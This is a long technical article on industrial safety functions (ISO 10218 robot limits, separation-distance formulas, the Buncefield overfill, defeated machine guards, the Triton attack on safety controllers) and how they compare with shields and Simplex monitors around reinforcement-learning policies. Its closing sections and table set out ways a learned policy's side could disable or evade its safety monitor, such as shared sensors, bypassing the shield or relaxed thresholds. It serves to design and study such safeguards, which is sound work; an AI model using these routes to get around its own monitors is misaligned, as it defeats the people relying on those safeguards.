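If a robot has a speed limit of 250 mm/s and a faulty program calls for 1,000 mm/s, the motion controller follows the program and the arm speeds up. A safety controller, typically with two processors, calculates the arm's speed from the joint positions and stops the arm when the speed passes 250 mm/s, whatever the cause. The designer can also give the limit to the motion controller, which then slows the arm in advance and avoids most of these stops, much as minimum fire can keep the heater from tripping.

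Other safety functions restrict the arm's position or check that it remains still. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* notes that the maker can also fit mechanical stops to the joints. These stops work even if every computer fails. The same limits would hold if a learned policy replaced the motion program, because none of them depends on how the commands are generated.

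Part 2 of the current standard, which ISO (2025) published alongside part 1 in February 2025, deals with complete robot applications. Under the 2011 edition, nearly all safety functions had to meet PL d with a category 3 structure. The new edition has a default for each function, and designers can depart from it if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions gives these examples:

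| Safety function | When it is required | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop, for example when a guard opens | Always | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Speed limit of at most 250 mm/s | Always | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling switch, which an operator has to hold while the robot moves | Under certain conditions | PL d or SIL 2 |

The automatic protective stop has to be more reliable than the emergency stop, which makes sense if the emergency stop button is only a supplement. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required functions in part 1, up from a few in 2011. According to IBF Solutions, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them can presume they meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

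The robot maker supplies the safety functions, but the company that installs the robot usually has to choose the limits, because it also chooses the tool and the workpiece. Even a perfectly reliable speed limit may be too high for a robot holding a knife. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard treats a robot on its own as a partly completed machine. The paper also lists robots outside the standard's scope, including medical robots, household products and service robots that interact with the public. Learned policies would be a natural fit for some of these.

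### How far away must a person be?

A fence gets in the way when a person and a robot have to work at the same table. One alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to people and the robot slows or stops when they come too close. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes this as a task for external observer systems, so the robot's own joint sensors are not enough.

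The simplest arrangement is a fixed zone around the robot that stops it when anyone enters. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, applies the formula in ISO 13855:

S = K × T + D + Z

S is the distance between the edge of the zone and the hazard. K is the speed of approach, T is the time from detection to standstill, D is how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for measurement errors. At a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and a response time of 0.3 seconds, the person covers 480 mm before the robot stops. With a sensor that can detect an upper arm, D is 388 mm and Z is 105 mm, so S is 973 mm. A slightly coarser sensor might miss the arm, which increases D to 850 mm and S to 1,450 mm.

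If the sensors track the person continuously, the distance can depend on how fast the robot is moving. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO has since worked into ISO 10218-2:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is how far the person can move before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C is again the reach before detection. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

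Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person walks at 1.6 m/s. C is 0.20 metres and the two position errors add up to 0.06 metres. All of these figures except the walking speed are invented.

- The person moves 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The robot moves 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before braking.
- The robot moves 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m while braking.

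The distance is therefore 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 1.15 m. With the same braking force, it would be 2.18 m at 2 m/s and 0.57 m at 0.25 m/s. The person's own movement is the largest term at 1 m/s, so the robot's response time matters more than you might expect from its braking distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes systems that recalculate the distance whenever the person or the robot moves.

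People adapt to these systems. In virtual reality trials reported by DGUV, cautious operators kept extra distance from the zone, while others took the quickest route and accepted that they would sometimes enter it, as long as they lost little output. This second group treated a protective stop as part of the job, which a process operator would hardly do with a trip.

### A shield for a trained arm

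Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a shield on the principle of speed and separation monitoring. Their simulated robot arm had six joints and stood on a table where a person was working. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chose new joint positions every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checked the arm's movement every 4 milliseconds:

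1. A planner works out a path to the joint positions that the policy has chosen.
2. The shield takes the next short step along this path and adds a complete braking manoeuvre to it.
3. It calculates all the space that the person's body could occupy before the arm has stopped, and the space that the arm would sweep through.
4. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm takes the step. If they might, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

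The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards. By induction, it can always stop before a person comes within its range. The proof doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, so it holds from the first day of training, when the policy acts almost at random.

In each of two experiments, Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the shield and one without. The person's movements came from a motion capture recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with random shifts in position and timing.

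When the arm had to reach random goals, the unshielded policy had dangerous collisions in about 20 percent of episodes, while the shielded policy had none. By the end of training, both reached the goal in about 65 percent of episodes. In about another 10 percent of the shielded episodes, the person walked into the arm while it was standing still, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. The remaining shielded episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

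In the other experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25 percent of episodes later, and it never learned to reach the goal. The shielded policy was both safer and more successful, because it learned to go around the person. A collision ended the episode, so by preventing collisions the shield probably gave the policy more chances to discover the longer route.

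However, each training run covered at most 33 hours of simulated time. Testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a safety function meets the upper limit on the failure rate for PL d. The case for the shield therefore rests on the proof, which assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s and that the system measures the positions of all the person's joints within a known error. The proof also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, although Thumm and Althoff cite a method that allows for deviations.

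The condition on measurement is probably the hardest to meet in a factory, because a hand can disappear behind a box or the robot's arm. The policy also receives the positions of the person's head and wrists, so if it shared a tracking system with the shield, losing track of a hand could cause both a dangerous movement and a failure to stop it. This is the same problem as the shared level sensor in the tank. Light curtains would be an alternative, but Thumm and Althoff note that the arm would then have to move more conservatively.

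### Fewer stops and permitted contact

The later work deals largely with the drawbacks of stopping the robot. Abrupt braking strains it and is uncomfortable for people nearby. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a shield of this type intervened in 2.5 percent of a trained policy's steps, and in up to 7.5 percent early in training. They added a check that replaces a risky action before the shield has to brake, which cut interventions to about 0.25 percent with little or no loss of performance. They also deployed the policies on a real robot arm.

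The obvious alternative is to subtract reward whenever the shield intervenes. In a simulated navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference, but with a penalty of 0.1 the policy prioritized avoiding interventions above all else and performed much worse at the task.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, let the arm touch people if it does so gently enough. Their shield checks whether a contact could trap a body part or would only push it away, because a person can withstand much harder contact when free to move. It then limits the arm's kinetic energy accordingly. They recorded six people doing five tasks beside a stationary robot, and simulated how much of its normal path the robot would have completed under different safety methods:

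| Method | Share of path completed | Provably safe under their assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 250 mm/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible, as in 2022 | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit contact energy by type of contact | 92.6% | Yes |

The low speed limit fails the safety test because a sharp tool can injure someone even at 250 mm/s. In trials on a real arm, the new shield reached 93.7 percent and the 2022 method 55.9 percent. All contact forces measured in the clamping tests stayed within their limits.

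These trials used a fixed pick-and-place motion instead of a learned policy, so they measure how much the shield reduces performance but not how it affects learning. The new shield also adds the assumptions that people will not move into a harmful contact themselves and that no body part will approach faster than 1.6 m/s. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2 m/s as the speed for arms and hands, which could matter when someone works very close to the robot.

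Later research has further reduced unnecessary stops. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses the person's acceleration as well as speed to predict how close the person and robot will come while the robot brakes. The controller adjusts the robot's motion to keep this predicted distance safe. Two versions were tested on a real industrial arm. One tended to make excessive evasive movements, and the other strayed 63 percent less from the planned path.

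Machine learning can also help plan work around the safety function or supply its input. The scheduler in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) learns from process data when the safety system is likely to slow the robot, and plans tasks around those slowdowns. It leaves the safety functions unchanged, so a bad prediction should only cause delays. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* instead uses deep learning to locate the people whose distance determines the permitted speed. If the network fails to detect someone, the robot could move too fast. New EU machinery law has special rules for some safety components that use machine learning.

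## How interlocks are bypassed, neglected and attacked

An interlock that meets every separation rule when a plant opens can still lose its independence in service. A maintenance crew may leave it disabled after a test, or operators may override it to finish a startup. An attacker who reaches its controller over a network may rewrite its logic. The calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) normally excludes these events.

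### Two safeguards at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot had two safeguards against overfilling, each with its own sensor. A gauge showed the level on a control room screen and triggered three alarms. Above the alarm levels, an independent high-level switch was there to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm. Both failed on the night of 10 December 2005. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the British regulators for major hazards, gives the sequence:

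1. **6:50 p.m.:** Petrol began to flow into the tank, which held 6 million litres.
2. **3:05 a.m.:** The gauge stuck. Its reading stopped rising below the alarm levels, so none of the three alarms could sound.
3. **5:37 a.m.:** The switch had not reacted, and petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across.
4. **6:01 a.m.:** Someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump.

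Nobody died, but more than 40 people suffered injuries, and the fire lasted five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. That is about 50 failures a year, or 500 times the 0.1 a year that companies usually assume for a control loop. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never identified the cause. The supervisors logged only some of the faults, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge failed.

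The switch dated from July 2004 and had a lever for testing it. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, as a rising tank lid would have. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect low levels too, in which case the tester would lower the lever. But on a high-level switch, lowering the lever only disabled the switch. Between tests, a padlock had to hold the lever horizontal. TAV had not made this clear, and Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. After a test, the lever either stayed in the disabled position or could drop into it.

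The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that a device works immediately after a proof test. At Buncefield, testing could leave the switch disabled, so more frequent tests would not have helped.

The supervisors relied on three alarms to know when a tank was nearly full, and sometimes let the level pass even the highest. As the gauge became less reliable, they depended more on the switch, and one of them asked for a second switch as a backup. But the switch was often inoperable, which left them dependent on the gauge. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, managers never examined the combined unreliability of the two devices. Although the two had separate sensors, the same contractor looked after both and the same managers failed to follow up their faults, so multiplying their PFDs would have given too reassuring a result.

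The supervisors had few other ways to notice the problem. Their screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. They could not see the flow in the pipeline, which rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The screen also had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know that.

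Even at the lower flow, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered the tank while the level reading stayed the same. Comparing the flow with the level could have exposed the fault. According to a paper on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge system had a function to detect such discrepancies, but apparently nobody had set it up correctly for this tank. The Competent Authority describes a similar alarm only in later versions of the system.

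After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal. The pin is a better remedy than a clearer instruction about the padlock because it works even if a technician forgets. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) begins with the systematic assessment of safety integrity levels (SILs), and its next nine recommendations concern high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tanks. Industry and regulators then wrote guidance on all 25 recommendations, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

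### Why false trips lead to bypasses

The switch at Buncefield was disabled unintentionally, but elsewhere people disable safeguards deliberately. One reason is false trips, in which a safety function acts when there is no hazard. Uber likewise delayed its test car's emergency braking because of false detections.

A sensitive safety function causes some false trips. *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (Todd and Kwiatkowski, 2016) describes the trade-off at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A protection system that tolerates fewer irregularities generally makes a machine safer, but it also stops the machine more often.

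Redundancy can make false trips more common. Suppose the fired heater has two flow sensors, either of which can trip it. In this invented example, each sensor causes 0.2 false trips a year, and real losses of flow occur 0.1 times a year. In ten years the crew will experience about four false trips and one real one. They have to purge and relight the heater after each trip, which gives them a motive to override the next one and restart, and they will usually be right to suspect a sensor.

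A common solution is to install three sensors and trip the heater only if at least two of them indicate low flow. If technicians repair a faulty sensor within three days, two separate faults will overlap and cause a false trip only about once in 500 years, although common causes will add some false trips. With the earlier figures for sensor failures and a common cause share of 10 percent, the PFD rises only slightly, from 0.00053 for the pair to about 0.00058. Because false trips are rarer, the crew has far less reason to bypass the trip.

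Even short bypasses can matter more than the reliability of the equipment. If the crew bypasses the heater trip, with its PFD of 0.005, for one eight-hour shift a month, the trip is out of service 1.1 percent of the time, and its PFD becomes

0.011 + 0.989 × 0.005 ≈ 0.016.

That is about three times the calculated value and puts the trip at SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. The sum also assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. In the Rotterdam furnace fire, the crew had overridden the low-flow trip to restart a furnace whose pump had just failed, so a demand was almost certain.

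### Defeated guards on German machines

Two German studies surveyed safety specialists on how often people defeat machine safeguards. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on 940 general questionnaires and an analysis of 202 actual cases, mostly from the metalworking industry. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey of 839 people from many industries.

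| | 2006 study | Survey of 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total in the later survey may not mean an improvement, because the first study counted devices and the second counted machines, although a DGUV press release applied the older figure to machines as well. In the wood and metal industries, the later survey's total was 39.6 percent. Still, 57 percent of its respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, and only 19 percent believed it had become more common.

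All these figures are specialists' estimates rather than results from inspecting a random sample of machines. DGUV recruited respondents partly at safety trade fairs and through social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the problem. But even a large error would leave the share of defeated safeguards far above the equipment's failure rates. If 14 percent of guard interlocks are permanently out of use, the average interlock cannot have a risk reduction factor above about 7, however reliable its relays are.

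People most often defeat safeguards when they need to see or adjust a moving machine. In the later survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting, 52 percent setup and 51 percent repair. People defeated movable guards, such as interlocked doors, most often. They defeated light barriers and similar devices least often, since these get in the way less. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines could not perform certain tasks unless someone defeated a safeguard. Operators also rated the danger of defeating safeguards much lower than inspectors did, and in many cases nobody penalised them for it. KANBrief (2012) adds that people defeat safeguards even on machines with a safe setup mode if that mode restricts their view or slows the work.

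Half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and 21 percent had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat one. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. Accidents from defeated safeguards had occurred in 36.8 percent of the companies that tolerated the practice and 17.9 percent of the others. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because someone who has investigated an accident is also more likely to know what the managers knew. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated safeguards in Germany.

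### Keeping a bypass under control

Process plants can't simply forbid bypasses, because technicians have to test and repair sensors while the process runs. Suppose a technician has to replace the only flow sensor of the heater's trip. A sound procedure might go like this:

1. The technician requests a bypass of this one function, and somebody who doesn't answer for production approves it.
2. The company puts a substitute in place. For example, an operator watches a separate flow gauge and has instructions to close the fuel valve if the flow drops.
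3. The technician turns a key switch to start the bypass. An indication in the control room stays on until it ends.
4. After eight hours the bypass expires, and extending it requires a new approval.
5. The technician tests the trip with the new sensor, and a second person confirms that the bypass is off.

Finding a substitute for this trip is the hardest part, because an operator's response is credited with too little risk reduction. The company would have to install a temporary second sensor or shut the heater down.

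The German figures on superiors suggest that approval is of little use if the person who grants it also wants production to continue. Time limits address people's tendency to get used to a missing safeguard. At Buncefield, another busy petrol tank operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months. An indicator in the control room can help the next shift, but it may lose its effect if several bypasses are always active.

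CERN has gone further by making some bypasses end automatically. Each beam of its Large Hadron Collider is designed to store about 360 megajoules, enough to wreck parts of the machine. Interlocks protect the equipment by removing the beam if something goes wrong, and a separate system protects people. During setup, operators can "mask" certain interlocks so that the machine disregards them, but CERN allows this only at low beam intensity. According to *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016), the interlock controllers ignore the masks above a set intensity, even if nobody has removed them.

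According to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016), CERN's engineers chose masks because the alternative was to loosen many individual limits during setup, and staff might have made errors when restoring them. The engineers' first definition of a safe beam proved too strict for some of the work, so an expert may relax it for certain tests. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) justifies the extra freedom on the grounds that a weak beam can do less damage, and states that this freedom must disappear at higher intensity.

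The same idea could work on a furnace. If the override of the low-flow trip worked only while the main fuel valve was closed, technicians could still test the sensor, but the crew in Rotterdam could not have fired the furnace without flow.

The most lasting way to prevent bypassing is to remove the motive for it. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes, or alternatives such as an enabling switch or a control that moves the machine only while someone holds it. A worker could then watch the tool run at low speed with the guard open, and let go to stop it. In the DGUV survey, 72 percent of respondents favoured intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery, and 67 percent wanted a clear commitment from management.

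### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a refinery and tried to reprogram them. The British government says the refinery was in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy notes that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea. The malware, called Triton, was made for Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which serve as the logic solver of a safety instrumented system (SIS).

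The Triton attackers gained remote access to the SIS engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to write safety programs and load them into the controllers. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes this finding from FireEye, the security firm that published the first analysis. The US later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute. Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* uses the indictment to explain how attackers can move from a company's office network into the networks that control its plant. Even if the safety controllers had their own sensors and valves, attackers could still reach them from outside the plant.

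According to the US Department of Justice, the attack failed because the malware caused a fault in the safety system, which responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. Some of the controllers had entered what FireEye called a failed safe state. Safety controllers are built to stop the process when they detect a fault in themselves, and they did so here even though an attacker had caused the fault. The shutdowns prompted the owner to start an investigation, which uncovered the malware.

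Security Affairs reports that FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the attackers shut the plant down by accident while preparing to cause physical damage. The US Department of Justice alleges that their access allowed them to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. If the malware had worked without causing a fault, it might have disabled the trips while everything appeared normal. Shutting down on a fault limited the harm from this attack, but it might not stop a more careful one.

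The same group later broke into a second facility. According to SC Magazine, FireEye believed the group had been inside for almost a year before it reached the SIS workstation. A company has many chances to detect an intruder in that time, but proof tests of valves and sensors are unlikely to reveal one.

A firewall between the control system and the SIS makes this route harder. The 61508 Association distinguishes an integrated architecture, which still allows a separate security zone for the SIS, from a common architecture, which puts both systems in the same zone. A shared engineering workstation weakens even separate zones because it must connect to both.

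### Adding attacks to the risk assessment

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the SIS, which the 2003 edition did not. Under clause 8.2.4, the assessment has to cover:

- the devices in its scope
- the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities, including deliberate attacks on hardware and programs
- the possible consequences and their likelihood
- every phase from design to maintenance
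- any further risk reduction that the plant needs
- the measures already taken against the threats.

The company may combine this with an assessment of the whole control system, and Ed Marszal of Kenexis considers that essential. Disabling an SIS does no harm as long as the process stays within its limits. To cause a disaster, an attacker would normally also have to take over the basic process control system (BPCS) and push the process outside those limits. Random faults in both systems rarely coincide, but an attacker can make both fail at the same time.

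Marszal and a colleague developed a method that starts with the scenarios in the plant's ordinary hazard study. For each one, the team asks whether an attacker could cause the initiating event and disable every protection layer through a network. On the heater, this might be possible if the flow loop, the minimum-fire logic and the trip all run on programmable controllers. The company could then add a safeguard without software, such as a trip made of relays, or strengthen its network security according to how serious the consequences would be. The team can drop a scenario if a spring-loaded relief valve alone can prevent the harm, because nobody can disable the spring remotely.

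*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) instead includes attacks in the layer calculation. Its example is a chemical reactor with a tolerable frequency of one overflow in a million years. Without attacks, the layers other than the SIS would let through 113 overflows in that time, so the SIS would need a risk reduction factor of 113.

They then assign probabilities to the attacks. In their chosen design, an attack on the BPCS succeeds with a probability of 0.033 and a direct attack on the SIS with 0.003. The two systems also exchange data. An attacker who controls the BPCS can use this link to take over the SIS with a probability of 0.0426, and the reverse route succeeds with a probability of 0.28. The probability that the attacker compromises both systems is therefore about

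0.033 × (0.003 + 0.0426) + 0.003 × 0.28 ≈ 0.0023.

Treating the two compromises as independent would give about 0.00015, which is 16 times too low. The link creates a common cause, even though the two systems share no sensor or valve.

With these attacks included, the SIS hardware needs a risk reduction factor of about 500 instead of 113, to compensate for the times when an attack disables it. Blocking the route from the BPCS to the SIS would lower the requirement to about 210 in the same formula. If a direct attack on the SIS succeeds with a probability above about 0.0067, even hardware that never fails cannot meet the target.

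The method's weakness is the attack probabilities it uses. Tantawy and colleagues took them partly from their own penetration tests and partly from a database of known vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed data on attacks like the data on equipment failures. Near the limit, changing the probability of a direct attack by 0.001 can change the required factor by about 80 percent. A real attacker may also learn from failed attempts, so the probability may not stay constant. The calculation is useful for comparing designs, such as the same plant with and without the link, but it can't show that a plant is safe from attack. Marszal's method doesn't need these probabilities to find the scenarios in which every layer is exposed.

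### Changing the safety logic

Companies normally require much less formality to change a BPCS than to change an SIS. One reason is that people tend to notice errors in a BPCS sooner. If an engineer makes a mistake in the heater's firing logic, the outlet temperature will probably drift within hours and somebody will correct it. A mistake in the low-flow trip may stay hidden until the pump fails. The company also relies on the trip for much more risk reduction, so an error there removes more protection.

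A change to the trip can be unsafe even when there is a good reason for it. In the earlier example, the tubes survive for 20 minutes without flow, the trip acts after 5, and an operator needs 13 to restore the flow with the spare pump. Operators might ask for a 15-minute delay to avoid many restarts. But if the 20-minute estimate dates from when the heater fired less strongly, the tubes might now last only 12 minutes, less than the new delay. Before approving the change, the company has to return to the hazard analysis, check the safety time, have someone independent review the logic and test the trip again, because its earlier tests and calculations were for the old delay.

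Replacing a device can have the same effect as editing the program. According to the paper on the Joint Research Centre's website, Tank 912 at Buncefield originally had a high-level switch that technicians could not test. They could test the new switch, but its test lever added a new way to disable it. The operator's safety report required a formal review of such replacements, and nobody carried one out. A review should have covered the changes in the test procedure, which could have revealed what the padlock was for.

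Less formal control of changes to the BPCS is defensible only if those changes cannot affect the SIS or the assumptions behind it. At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the gauge's alarm settings. Fuel throughput had also grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal had closed, and this growth left less spare tank capacity and put more pressure on the supervisors. Such changes can make demands on the SIS more frequent without altering its logic. Retraining a learned policy could likewise make demands on its shield more frequent, even if the two ran on separate computers.

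## Shields and interlocks compared part by part

Running a learned policy and its shield on separate computers prevents only some of the faults that could cause both to fail. A shield also needs a specification, a model, sensors, a fallback and people to maintain it, and developers can share each of these with the policy or keep it separate.

### How a shield finds the safe actions

Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 to enforce safety rules on ordinary control programs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their method needs a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of everything the environment might do. They write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about events over time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least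 three seconds".

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The policy tries to save energy. The shield comes from a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses the flows and tries to cause a violation:

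1. The algorithm marks every situation that already breaks the specification.
2. It also marks every situation from which the environment can force the tank into a marked one, whatever the controller does.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds nothing more to mark. From any unmarked situation, the controller can stay safe indefinitely.
4. When the policy later proposes an action, the shield checks where the action could lead. It passes the action if every possible result is unmarked, and otherwise substitutes one that meets this condition.

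The game for the tank has 602 states, and an ordinary desktop computer produced the shield in less than a second. The shield doesn't open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres would reach 99 at most, but a tank at 94 could fill completely.

A process engineer could find this limit by hand, and would set the limit for a trip by similar reasoning. But a shield has a limit for every combination of conditions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. This gives the policy as much freedom as possible but leaves no margin for errors in the model.

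Suppose, with invented figures, that the fired heater's tube metal warms by 0.5 °C a second after the flow stops, and keeps warming at this rate for 40 seconds after the shield cuts the fire. The shield would let the policy keep firing the heater until the metal was 20 °C below its limit. If deposits in the tubes doubled the rate of warming, the metal would overshoot the limit by 20 °C. The low-flow trip in the earlier example has far more margin, because it acts after 5 minutes and the tubes last for 20. Developers could give a shield a similar margin by assuming a faster rate of warming, but the shield would then intervene more often.

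The method has another weakness when the model is wrong. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the controller wins the game, because it has to succeed only in environments that match the abstraction. So if the water in the tank rose by 5 litres in one second, the shield as published would allow every later action. Safety controllers, by contrast, usually trip the plant when they detect a fault in themselves. The shield can recognise an impossible observation, so its developers could program it to switch to a fallback.

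When a hazard cannot be ruled out completely, a shield can block any action that makes the probability of harm within a set number of steps too high. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a limit of 10 percent over four steps, which a policy can meet by taking a certain risky action at most once. But the shield recalculates the risk at every step, on the assumption that the policy will act as safely as possible from then on. It therefore allows the risky action every time, and a policy that keeps taking it exceeds the limit. To compare the result with a tolerable frequency of harm, a company would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each decision.

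As the same article notes, the shield's specification is separate from the policy's learning objective, but the shield and the policy may still share a sensor, a processor or a valve.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

Control engineers had a similar arrangement two decades before shields reached reinforcement learning. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) describe Simplex, a technology from Carnegie Mellon University for safely changing control software while the system is running. It combines a complex controller that engineers don't fully trust, a simple one that they do, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system.

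Lui Sha, one of the developers of Simplex, presented the general idea behind it in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Foo's slides on the article, Sha's main condition for reliability is a simple and reliable core, and the degree of diversity matters less. A trip made of relays is about as simple as such a core can be.

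The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the system. It can do so only from certain states, which engineers call its region of attraction. For example, a controller that balances a pendulum upright can correct a small tilt but not a large one. If engineers underestimate this region as a precaution, the monitor switches too soon and the complex controller seldom runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore constructs the region during operation, based on current circumstances. Its experiments include a physical platform whose main controller learned by imitation.

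Engineers now call this family of methods runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on Simplex for systems with learned parts, and uses tests of the system to set thresholds for the safety layer. If those thresholds suit one version of the policy, retraining the policy could make them wrong even if the monitor stays the same.

Simplex and shields overlap, and researchers sometimes use both names for one design. The main difference is that a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues corrects individual actions, while a Simplex monitor switches to another controller until the danger has passed.

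Even a formally verified monitor depends on the computer it runs on. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) point out in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* that protection within the application is still vulnerable to errors in the operating system, middleware and processor. They designed hardware and software together to protect against these errors too.

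Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, keep everything on one chip but use a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. Neural networks run in one machine under Linux, which the team treats as untrustworthy. The other machine reads the sensors, drives the actuators, and runs the monitor and the backup controller. The hypervisor also reserves memory bandwidth for each machine, so that a busy network can't slow the monitor down. They chose one chip because separate computers add more size, weight and power consumption than many robots can accommodate. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, where the backup prevented faults in the learned part from causing failures.

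### Nine parts

The table compares the heater's low-flow trip with the simplest kind of shield, which is extra code that the policy's developers run alongside the policy. The last column gives one way a fault or change on the policy's side could also disable the shield.

| Part | Low-flow trip | Plain shield | How the policy's side could disable the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A fixed limit from the hazard analysis | A logical formula, perhaps adjusted during operation | The policy performs well, and the shield relaxes its limit |
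| Sensors | A separate flow meter | The policy's sensors | One wrong reading misleads both |
| State estimate | The flow reading itself | Often combined from several readings | A shared vision program misses the hazard |
| Model | A safety time, estimated in advance | A prediction of where each action could lead | Both learn from the same bad data |
| Decision logic | Compares one reading with a limit | Finds the safe actions at every step | The policy's program freezes the computer |
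| Path to the actuator | A separate shut-off valve | The policy's firing valve | The valve jams, or the policy bypasses the shield |
| Fallback action | Close the valve and wait for a reset | Another action or controller, then back to the policy | The fallback needs the part that has failed |
| Development team | Separate people, with independent assessment | The policy's developers | They put the same mistake into both |
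| Testing in service | Scheduled proof tests | Whatever the developers arrange | The policy avoids danger, so shield failures stay hidden |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a shield with a probability threshold could relax that threshold as the policy becomes more proficient. In a process plant, this would be like letting a controller raise its own trip limit by performing well. A good record in normal operation is weak evidence of how the controller would handle a pump failure.

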